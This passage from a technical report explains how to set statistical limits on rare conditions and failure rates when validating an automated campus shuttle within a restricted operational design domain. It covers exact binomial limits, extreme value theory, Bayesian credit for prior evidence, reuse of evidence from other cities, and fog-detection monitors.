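Counting can also give a tighter limit than Cantelli's inequality, even with few records. If the developer measures 77 cyclists and none reaches 35 km/h, the 95% upper limit is about 3.8%. Cantelli's inequality is mainly useful when only the mean and standard deviation have been published, not the measurements. Its limit is certain if the mean and variance are correct, while a 95% limit from counting can be too low in up to one log in 20.

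When the event has occurred *k* times in *n* trips, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves this equation:

Σ (n choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing *k* events or fewer. Statisticians call the solution the exact binomial limit because it comes directly from the probability of each count. It assumes only that the trips are independent and represent future use.

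When 100 of 20,000 logged trips are foggy, the observed share is 0.5% and the upper limit is about 0.59%. The developer earlier calculated that the shuttle could fail on 2.3 in 10,000 foggy trips and still meet the regulator's target. Using 0.59% instead lowers the allowable failure rate to about 1.9 in 10,000, so with a log of this size, allowing for chance makes the requirement only a little stricter.

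Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, use the same approach for computer simulations of systems such as nuclear power plants. They calculate that to claim, with 95% probability, that at least 99% of runs would be acceptable, an engineer needs 297 runs if all are acceptable, 472 if one is not, and 626 if two are not. A single event therefore lengthens the required log by about 60% but does not rule out the claim.

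They also consider an engineer who takes the largest of *N* results as the limit. The confidence that at least a share γ of future results will fall below that limit is 1 − γᴺ. If the developer measures 2,995 cyclists and designs the shuttle for the fastest, it can be 95% confident that at most 1 cyclist in 1,000 will be faster. This holds for any continuous distribution of speeds, including one with several peaks.

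The developer must choose the number of cyclists to measure before measuring any. Suppose exactly 1 in 1,000 cyclists exceeds 35 km/h, and the developer discards the log and starts again each time a fast cyclist appears. Each attempt to record 2,995 slow cyclists in a row has a 5% chance of success, so 14 attempts give the developer a better than even chance of obtaining a log with no fast cyclists.

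Some conditions are easier to count per hour or per year than per trip. The limits then come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period when they happen independently at a constant rate. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) calculates such limits for road junctions in Leeds. For a junction with three crashes in three years, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so three events are too few to determine the rate to within a factor of ten.

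The confidence level matters less than the number of records. Raising it from 95% to 99% requires about 54% more event-free trips. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, so a developer has to state and defend one.

### The cost of Hoeffding's inequality

Textbooks often use Hoeffding's inequality to show how quickly an observed frequency approaches the true one. It applies to any quantity with known lower and upper limits. An event that either happens or doesn't can be recorded as 1 or 0, so it qualifies. If *p̂* is the observed frequency in *n* independent trials:

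P(p ≥ p̂ + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The developer chooses the margin *t* and solves for *n*. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million trials. Chebyshev's inequality would require 5 million, because its bound falls in proportion to 1/*n*, while Hoeffding's falls exponentially.

Yet 2,995 event-free trials are enough to show that a frequency is below 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer fix the margin in advance, whatever the observed frequency turns out to be, so the margin must be wide enough for an event that happens half the time, which produces the most random variation. The exact binomial limit is tighter for rare events because they produce far less variation. For 100 foggy trips in 20,000, Hoeffding's upper limit is 1.4%, more than twice the exact limit of 0.59%. With no fog in 1.5 million trips, the exact limit would be 2 in a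 million.

Hoeffding's inequality is useful for deciding how much data to log when nobody knows how common a condition is. If the developer already believes the condition is rare, the inequality gives a sample size hundreds of times larger than necessary.

### Several conditions at once

A domain usually excludes more than one condition. Suppose the developer has shown that fog affects at most 0.59% of trips and ice at most 0.1%, each at 95% confidence. Then at most 0.69% of trips have fog or ice, but confidence in this combined limit falls to 90% because either individual limit could be wrong.

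The developer can't multiply the two limits to get a limit for trips with both fog and ice, because fog and ice tend to occur together, like Wiesbrock's lightning and storms. Pál and Makai similarly warn that testing dependent quantities one at a time can lead to wrong decisions about safety. To get a limit for the combination, the developer should count the trips that had both conditions.

The bound must also use the same unit as the requirement. The cyclist figures are per cyclist, but the regulator's target is per trip. If the shuttle meets 20 cyclists on an average trip and 0.1% of them are too fast, it meets an average of 0.02 fast cyclists per trip. By Markov's inequality, at most 2% of trips include one. Markov's inequality was nearly useless for the cyclists' speeds, but here it gives a good bound, which holds whether or not fast cyclists ride in groups.

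A count also provides no information about conditions outside the log. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) compares a mile driven through Manhattan's evening crowds with the same mile on empty streets at 3 a.m. The formula treats the two trips as identical evidence. For the shuttle, measuring 2,995 cyclists riding up a steep path would satisfy the formula but provide very little information about cyclists riding down it.

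### Extrapolating beyond the records

Counting events in *n* observations cannot show that a condition is rarer than about 3 in *n*. Analysts can use extreme value theory to try to estimate smaller probabilities from observations that came close to the condition. For example, if 50 of 5,000 cyclists exceeded 25 km/h, the distribution of their speeds may indicate how many would exceed 35 km/h.

The usual method is called peaks over threshold. The analyst chooses a high threshold *u* and keeps only the amounts by which records exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these exceedances approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution once the threshold is high enough. The probability of exceeding a higher value *x* is then:

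P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ b)^(−1/ξ)

The log supplies P(X > u), which is 1% in this example. The analyst fits the other two numbers to the exceedances. The scale *b* describes their typical size, and the shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) describes how quickly the tail thins out:

- If ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum, at *u* + *b* ÷ |ξ|, and nothing can exceed it.
- If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially.
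- If ξ is positive, the tail falls more slowly, and very large values remain possible.

Suppose the scale is 2 km/h. The table shows how the estimate for 35 km/h depends on the shape.

| Shape parameter ξ | Cyclists above 35 km/h, per million |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 173 |
| 0.2 | 313 |

With 50 exceedances, chance alone typically shifts the estimated shape by about 0.14, so the data could not reliably distinguish neighbouring rows. At ξ = −0.2 the fitted distribution ends at exactly 35 km/h, which taken literally would mean that no cyclist can ride faster. In this example, the developer should use the upper end of the plausible range rather than the best estimate. Even 313 per million is lower than the 600 per million that counting would give if none of the 5,000 cyclists exceeded 35 km/h.

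The choice of threshold is another source of error. If it is too low, the exceedances include ordinary riding and the formula may not fit, and if it is too high, too few records remain. Analysts plot the average exceedance and the fitted parameters against the threshold and look for a range where the average changes in a straight line and the parameters stay stable. Liu and colleagues used this method in one simulation to choose a threshold of 1.1 seconds before a collision.

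*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) uses block maxima, the most extreme value in each fixed period, to avoid choosing a threshold, and describes peaks over threshold as highly sensitive to that choice. Peaks over threshold also usually requires analysts to combine clusters of related records, since one close encounter can produce dozens of readings in a dense log. Liu and colleagues prefer it because earlier studies found it more effective at predicting crashes. Block maxima keeps only one value per period, even if the period contains several near misses, so the choice of method depends partly on how much data the analyst can do without.

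### From near-collisions to collisions

Road safety researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses. They measure how close each encounter came to a collision and extrapolate to the point where a collision occurs. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tested this on data from a 250,000 km field trial. Their estimates were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Simply counting collisions over 250,000 km, and finding none, would show only that they happen less than about once every 83,000 km.

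*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson) found that the choice of how to measure closeness to a collision significantly changes the conclusions. One kind of measure reaches its limit at impact, and another reaches it earlier, when a collision has become unavoidable. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) found that the earlier point works better, and that some methods of fitting the curve give more weight to the most extreme records, which can change the estimate.

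This is encouraging evidence for extrapolation, but it covers only rear-end collisions and human drivers. The researchers also had crash statistics to check their estimates against. A developer who extrapolates to an event without such statistics can't tell which measure of closeness is right. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes the approach as very promising but reports that there are no published criteria for choosing a measure.

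According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues have since used similar methods to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from near misses recorded by automated vehicles' own sensors.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how fragile the extrapolation can be. They used a machine-learning model of human driving to simulate one hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds. For each near miss, they recorded the shortest time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would have taken to hit each other if neither had changed course or speed. They then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to each run separately and averaged the predictions, and also fitted it to all five runs combined.

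At one junction, which had 1 crash a year, the separate fits predicted 1.79 a year and the combined fit predicted 0.01. The threshold was 1.40 seconds, so a crash lies 1.40 seconds beyond it, and the combined fit's tail ends at about 1.43 seconds beyond it. The low prediction therefore depends on the last 0.03 seconds of a curve fitted to much milder events. At another junction, the combined fit's tail ended before it reached a crash, so it predicted none, although there had been two in three years.

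The separate fits gave predictions within the 95% limits for the actual crash rate at all five junctions, and the combined fits did so at three. This is a lenient test, since the limits for three crashes in three years span more than a factor of ten. The model's own simulated crashes were a much worse guide, implying 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had 2.67. Liu and colleagues think the training data contained many near misses but few or no crashes, so the model learned to reproduce only the near misses. A developer should be equally wary of estimating a rare condition's frequency from how often a simulator produces it.

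### Which limit is strong enough

How strong a limit the developer needs depends on what it has to justify. With the shuttle parked in fog, it has 1.86 dangerous failures per million trips against a target of 3, which leaves 1.14. Suppose the 1.86 excludes failures caused by cyclists above 35 km/h, and the developer allows all of the remaining 1.14 for those failures. Dividing 1.14 per million by the share of trips with such a cyclist gives the permitted failure rate on those trips. The table again assumes 20 cyclists per trip.

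| Evidence about fast cyclists | Share of cyclists | Share of trips | Permitted failures on those trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli's inequality | 3.8% | 77% | 1 in 675,000 |
| None among 2,995 cyclists | 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 17,500 |
| Extreme value fit, ξ = 0.2 | 0.031% | 0.6% | 1 in 5,500 |
| Extreme value fit, ξ = 0 | 0.0067% | 0.13% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Normal distribution | 0.00003% | 0.0006% | 1 in 5 |

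The shares in the first two rows are upper limits, and those in the other rows are estimates that hold only if the fitted or assumed shape is right. With Cantelli's inequality, the requirement for fast cyclists is nearly as strict as if every trip included one. Under the normal distribution, the shuttle would be allowed to fail on one in five trips with a fast cyclist. But if the electric bikes are real and 1% of cyclists are too fast, up to 20% of trips would include a fast cyclist, and a shuttle that just met this requirement could have 40,000 dangerous failures per million trips.

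Counting is the best basis for relaxing a requirement by a factor of ten or a hundred. It is also precise enough for rules with broad bands, such as SORA's population density bands. An extreme value fit can support a further relaxation if several thresholds and fitting methods give similar estimates and the developer uses the upper end of the range.

None of this evidence would let the developer drop the requirement. If the shuttle always failed dangerously when it met a fast cyclist, trips that meet one would have to be rarer than 1.14 per million. To show this by counting, the developer would need about 2.6 million trips without a fast cyclist, or 36 years at 200 trips a day. Even the normal distribution's estimate of 6 such trips per million is too high. The university could instead build barriers that force cyclists to slow down before they reach the shuttle's route. The developer would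 then need evidence that the barriers work, which is much easier to collect than evidence that fast cyclists are rare enough.

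## How much test evidence a restricted domain needs

To calculate the risk sum, the developer needs to know how often the shuttle fails in a condition, as well as the limit on how often that condition occurs. Most of the evidence about failures comes from tests. Because a smaller domain contains fewer conditions, it needs less of some kinds of test evidence, but not of the simplest kind.

### Tests with no failures

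The simplest test is to run the system on demands drawn at random from real use and watch for dangerous failures. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of handling about 4,600 without a failure. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give 4,602 failure-free demands as enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The claim holds only if the testers notice every failure and each kind of demand is as common in the test as in actual use.

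By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below *p* at 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ *p* failure-free demands, and at 99% it takes about 4.6 ÷ *p*. Neither number depends on the size of the domain, so keeping the campus shuttle parked in fog does not reduce the number of test trips it needs. To show at 95% confidence that the shuttle has at most 3 dangerous failures per million trips, the developer needs about a million trips without a dangerous failure, which would take nearly 14 years at 200 trips a day.

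Excluding fog does make the shuttle more likely to pass a test of a million trips without a failure. Its failure rate falls from 6.85 to 1.86 per million trips, which raises its chance of passing from about 0.1% to 16%. Even a shuttle that meets the limit would usually fail this test, because only a system much safer than the limit is likely to have no failures in that many trips.

Excluding a condition from the domain saves more testing when that condition would need a separate test. To keep fog in the domain, the developer would have to show that the shuttle fails on at most 2.3 in 10,000 foggy trips, which takes about 13,000 foggy trips without a failure. The campus has one foggy trip a day, so the test would last more than 35 years. If the shuttle stays parked in fog, the developer doesn't need this test.

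Targets for road vehicles are far stricter than 1 in 1,000. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues compare their own method with RAND's in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They cite RAND's estimate that showing a death rate 20% below the human one would take about 5 billion miles, during which cars with that rate would have about 43 fatal accidents.

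When Zhao and colleagues wrote, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million automated miles on public roads. By February 2026 it had driven more than 200 million without a human driver, according to Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The largest fleet can now collect evidence on the scale that RAND described, but it is already carrying passengers while it does so. Its software also changes along the way, so the miles do not all come from the same system.

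A restriction can make direct testing practical if it justifies a less strict safety target. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a limit on how sharply it can steer. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and about 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that automated vehicles on farms or industrial sites could also have less strict targets. For a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, the classical test takes about 3,000 miles.

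### Testing the parts instead of the vehicle

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building a vehicle first and then trying to measure its safety only by driving it. For BMW's level 3 traffic-jam system, they instead designed redundant parts, collected data on how each part performs in each hazardous scenario, and combined the results in simulations. The system's narrow domain reduces the number of scenarios that need data.

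They illustrate the saving with a car that has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Starting from the assumption that every miss rate is equally plausible, the estimated chances of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

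p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

This gives an estimate of 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers testing the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as much data, to reach the same estimate.

The reduction in test evidence depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently of one another, which Werling and colleagues assume in this first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles. In the worst case, every miss by either of the two better sensors coincides with a miss by the third. The car would then fail to brake for 3 in 1,000 pedestrians, about 270 times as many as under independence. A thousand encounters contain too few misses to rule this out. The BMW framework therefore has a separate step for analysing dependence between sensors.

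Restricting the domain can help here by removing conditions that affect several sensors at once. Suppose each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog, and that 1% of encounters are foggy. Each sensor then misses about 2 in 1,000 overall, and an engineer who assumes independence would calculate 1.2 failures to brake per 100,000 encounters. The true figure is 28 because the misses cluster in fog, even if the sensors are independent within each kind of weather. Excluding fog from the domain would reduce the rate to 0.3 per 100,000.

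Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do not assume that detection failures are independent. Their simplified car drives at constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. It starts to brake when it estimates that an object is within a set distance, which is longer than the braking distance, so it has several chances to detect the object in time. But successive sensor readings show nearly the same scene, so an object missed once may be missed every time. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of missing it throughout could be as high as the chance of missing it in the single most reliable reading. If each of five readings misses one object in ten, assuming independence would give a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but their method supports only the claim that the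 rate is at most 1 in 10.

Multiplying the chance that the car misses an object by how often objects appear gives the collision rate. If the road has less than one object per 100 km and the car misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, it will have less than one collision per 100,000 km. As with the limits for fog and ice, the doubts about the two limits add up, so 97.5% confidence in each supports 95% confidence in the conclusion.

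To show the miss rate at 97.5% confidence, the developer needs about 3,700 objects without a miss. Encountering that many on a road with one object every 100 km would take 370,000 km of driving, more than the 300,000 collision-free kilometres needed to test the whole car directly. The method therefore saves driving only if the developer can place realistic objects on a test track or reuse earlier results.

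A domain where objects are rare can then require less testing. On a road with one object per 1,000 km, the car could miss 1 in 100 and still meet the same collision limit, so about 370 test objects would be enough. To use this lighter requirement, the developer has to keep the car on such roads and show that the objects there are no harder to detect.

Engineers at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, relaxed a software requirement in a similar way in the early 1990s. The main protection software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop and colleagues describe how a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also protect the reactor and supported a stronger reliability claim. At 99% confidence, the change cuts the failure-free test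 from about 46,000 demands to 4,600. The regulators accepted the new figure on other evidence, and later tests supported it.

### Credit for prior evidence

A developer usually has some evidence before road tests begin, such as simulations, verified components or experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates these probabilities using the results. The initial probabilities are called the prior distribution. But few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test has no failures, the details they invent can decide the result.

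Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with this statement and uses the one that least supports the claim that the rate is at most *p*. After *n* miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least:

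θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is that automated cars are as safe as human drivers, and the goal is to be 100 times safer. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim, a quarter of the RAND figure. The formula gives 273 million miles for an assessor who starts at 50%, almost the same as RAND, and 476 million for one who starts at 10%.

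In the first case, the prior confidence is already 90%, and the 69 million miles raise it only to 95%. A regulator who does not accept the prior has little reason to accept the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle and does not use machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, and a restricted domain makes it easier to keep the subsystem simple.

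Conservative inference requires many more miles if a death occurs during testing. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, it requires 3.88 billion miles with 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

Even a short test can be useful when the main worry is that the system might be very unreliable. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. With the remaining 1% probability, the system could fail every time, so the expert can claim only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1%. After 50 failure-free demands, that bound falls to 0.057%, because a system that fails often would almost certainly have failed by then.

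For the same reason, an assumption that sounds cautious can produce an optimistic claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The assessor assigns the remaining 10% probability to a failure rate of about one in 480 demands. This is the most pessimistic choice for calculating the average failure rate after a test of 500 demands. If the system passes, the assessor's confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands rises to 96%.

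But a system that fails just over once in 1,000 demands would also be unacceptable, and it would be much more likely to pass the test. If the assessor assumes this kind of system instead, confidence reaches only 93.7%, which is too low. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior depends on the question, so a prior that gives a conservative estimate of the average can give an optimistic answer about a limit.

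### Evidence from a harder environment

A developer who narrows a domain may want to reuse test results from the wider one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, set out when this is valid. Let *tᵢ* be the share of demands of type *i* and *qᵢ* the chance of failure on such a demand. If environment A is harder than environment B, then:

Σ tᵢ(B) × qᵢ ≤ Σ tᵢ(A) × qᵢ

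The inequality holds if the types with high failure rates are more common in A and each *qᵢ* is the same in both places. Suppose the developer tests the shuttle on a river-valley campus where 5% of trips are foggy and 9.5% are rainy. It would have about 52 dangerous failures per million trips there, compared with 6.85 on the original campus. A low failure rate in the valley would therefore be good evidence of a low rate on the original campus, provided that fog, rain and clear weather are no harder to handle there.

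That last condition is difficult to verify. The streets may differ, or the developer may be wrong about which demands are difficult. Salako and colleagues therefore attach a probability φ to the claim that B is no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues calculate what this doubt costs a company that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in city A and wants to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers in city B:

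| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the company needs far more miles in city B than the 69 million it needed in city A. It started in A with 90% confidence that the cars met the ambitious goal, but for B it has only the weaker claim that B is probably no worse than A. If it could also justify starting with 90% confidence that the cars met the goal in B, it could assess B separately with 69 million miles.

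More success in A eventually stops raising confidence in B. Unless φ is 100%, a very long perfect record suggests that A may be exceptionally safe, and B could still be worse. In one set of examples, Salako and colleagues find that confidence in B peaks after roughly 500 million fatality-free miles in A and then declines. More miles in A can't remove doubt about how the cities compare, so the company needs evidence about their differences.

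IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, avoids the problem by accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict because a small change rarely makes earlier evidence irrelevant. Reusing that evidence is easiest to justify when the developer only removes a difficult condition. For example, φ should be close to 100% if a shuttle stays on the same campus but no longer runs in fog. It could be much lower if the shuttle moves to a less foggy campus with unfamiliar junctions.

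### Expanding in stages

Operators often begin with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence this approach can justify. They ask how likely the vehicles are to get through the next period without a mishap. A high probability of this is easier to show than a very low accident rate because the period is limited.

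The assessor starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. A system without such a fault will never cause a mishap through its design. If there is a fault, a mishap-free period makes a high failure rate less likely. Under worst-case assumptions about the failure rate if a fault exists, confidence that a future period will be mishap-free depends only on the initial probability and on how long that period is compared with the past one. The table shows how many future years each mishap-free year supports at about 95% confidence.

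| Initial probability of no dangerous fault | Fixed fleet | Fleet growing at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 0.41 years |
| 72% | 0.5 years | 0.22 years |
| 50% | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |

If a fixed-size fleet of shuttles completes two months without a mishap, we can be 92% confident that it will complete the next ten without one. If the fleet grows, that confidence covers a shorter period because more vehicles accumulate operating time faster. If a manufacturer doubles production after five years, the period drops from about 7.2 years to 5.8.

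The initial probability matters a great deal, and past projects give reason for caution. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had been through expensive development and checking.

Restricting the domain can make a high initial probability more credible. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars that must drive anywhere with vehicles that do a limited task in a controlled place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in a mine. The crane's safety monitor might only have to detect a fixed obstacle and brake, so engineers have a realistic chance of making it free of dangerous faults. On public roads, dangerous situations can be too complicated for such a simple monitor.

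The argument that a system has no faults fails after a single mishap. That is reasonable for a crane that should never have a mishap, but a large fleet of cars will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. At a rate of one serious accident per 100 million km, the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one in its first 10 million km and about a 50% chance in its first 70 million km.

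The model also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. It can justify more vehicles or longer operation, but not a move into new conditions. A year of safe shuttle operation in clear weather and rain provides almost no evidence about fog. If the university then wanted to run the shuttle in fog, the developer would need separate tests or a convincing argument that fog is no more dangerous.

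### Carrying crash records to another city

Jang examines how far Waymo's experience in one city applies to another. The purpose is to set insurance prices, for which actuaries have long had to combine a small local record with a larger general one. They give the local record a credibility weight between 0 and 1:

weight = miles driven locally ÷ (miles driven locally + *K*)

The constant *K* is large when crash rates vary little between cities compared with the random variation within each city. The study covers 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026.

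| City | Crashes per million miles | Weight of own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The overall rate is 5.59 crashes per million miles, counting all crashes reported to the US road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. This is roughly ten times the rate of liability claims. The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of the estimate. None of the four cities had reached that mileage in the period studied.

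The observed rate in Austin is 3.5 times that in Phoenix, so the general record can be a poor guide to a particular city. Jang tries to improve on it by measuring how similar the cities' operating domains are. A neural network compares small areas by their roads, land use, population and past crashes, and Jang combines the results into a similarity score for each pair of cities, where 1 means identical. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver 0.76 with Austin.

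In principle, a company entering Boston could then rely more on its record in San Francisco, but Jang's predictions for new cities are too low to use as they stand. The median predictions are 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, 0.98 for Denver and 0.68 for Miami, all far below the lowest observed rate of 2.90. The likely reason is that the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version in about 99% of the crash records.

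Jang also tests the approach by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that allow cities to differ predict much better than a single rate for all of them, but using the similarity score brings no consistent improvement over treating the cities as equally alike. Simulations suggest that detecting a benefit reliably would take about twelve cities, even if the score captures the differences that matter. With only four, a high similarity score is not a sound reason to test less in a new city.

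## Keeping the system inside its domain

Test results from a restricted domain apply only while the system stays inside that domain. For the campus shuttle, that depends on someone or something detecting fog in time.

### Four ways to prevent a domain exit

Gyllenhammar and colleagues present four strategies for preventing domain exits in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish research project that produced the paper, summarises them. The shuttle could use all four:

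1. The developer builds the limit into the product. Warg's example is a top speed of 60 km/h, which the system can guarantee without watching for anything. The shuttle's software could cap its speed at 25 km/h.
2. The system or operator checks the condition before accepting a trip. The shuttle might set out only if it can finish before dark.
3. The developer settles the condition once, when defining the domain. An engineer can survey the route and confirm that no slope is too steep.
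4. The system measures the condition as it drives. The shuttle needs this for fog that forms during a trip.

The choice depends on when the condition becomes known and whether a sensor can measure it.

| | Known before departure | Arises on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor can measure it | Heavy rain at the depot | Fog on the lower road |
| No sensor on the shuttle can measure it | An open day that brings crowds of small children | Ice that looks like wet paving |

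A dispatcher can use a calendar to plan for the open day. Closed roads are harder to handle, because the operator may know about planned roadworks but not about a burst water main. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists temporary changes and moving objects as hard-to-predict events that particularly limit automated vehicles.

The developer can replace the ice condition with one the shuttle can measure, such as an air temperature below 3 °C. Parking the shuttle on every cold day would avoid most of the ice but also cancel many safe trips.

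### How good the fog check has to be

Suppose a sensor keeps the shuttle parked whenever it detects fog. If the sensor misses 10% of foggy trips, the rate of dangerous failures rises from 1.86 to 2.36 per million trips. The sensor can miss at most about 23% of foggy trips before the rate exceeds the regulator's limit of 3.

The developer has now replaced a requirement on driving in fog with a requirement on detecting fog, which can be far easier to prove. Proving the driving requirement would take 13,000 foggy trips without a dangerous failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the check misses less than 23% of foggy trips takes only 12 tests in fog without a miss. These tests should fall on different days, because a check that works once will probably work again in the same fog. The shuttle can stay parked during the tests, so nobody is at risk.

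The tolerable miss rate depends on how often the shuttle fails when it drives in fog, because the product of the two rates must stay below about 2.3 in 10,000.

| Dangerous failures when driving in fog | Highest tolerable miss rate | Foggy trips needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 23% | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 130 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.23% | 1,320 |
| Every trip | 0.023% | 13,200 |

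If the shuttle always fails in fog, the exchange saves no testing at all.

The top row also requires many test trips, because showing that the shuttle fails on at most 1 in 1,000 foggy trips would itself take about 3,000 trips without a failure. It takes fewer trips to show that the miss rate and the failure rate in fog are each at most 1.5%, which is enough for their product to meet the limit. A safety driver could ride along on about 245 foggy trips while the check records its results without stopping the shuttle. If there are no misses and no dangerous failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that both rates are at most 1.5%. At one foggy trip a day, this takes eight months instead of 35 years.

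Excluding a condition from the domain helps when the condition is much easier to detect than to handle. Fog is a good candidate because a visibility meter can detect it without having to recognise pedestrians. Excluding wheelchair users would be unfair, and it would also work poorly, because the shuttle would have to recognise them in order to stay away from them, and poor recognition may be the very reason it is unsafe for them.

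False alarms matter too. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes scoring a monitor on the safety it adds, the hazards that remain and how much it reduces availability. If the fog check wrongly cancels 2% of fog-free trips, the shuttle loses about four good trips a day to avoid one foggy one, and staff may start to override the check.

### Monitors for known limits and unfamiliar inputs

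The fog check compares a measurement with a limit. A reading taken at departure may not hold for the whole trip, so *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) forecasts whether conditions will stay within their limits. One of its models treats a condition as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random change, and assumes that measurements of it are noisy.

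Suppose visibility is 140 metres, the limit is 100 metres, and random changes in visibility have a standard deviation of 10 metres over one minute. If the changes follow a normal distribution and the sensor is exact, the chance that visibility is below the limit is about 2% after four minutes and 9% after nine. The shuttle could therefore accept a short trip and refuse a long one at the same starting visibility.

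If visibility hovers around 100 metres, the shuttle may cross the boundary repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that a system could make many of these crossings unnoticed. If an error occurs while the system is outside its domain, a safe stop may depend on luck. A common engineering remedy is to use two limits, so that the shuttle stops when visibility falls to 100 metres and resumes only when it rises above 150.

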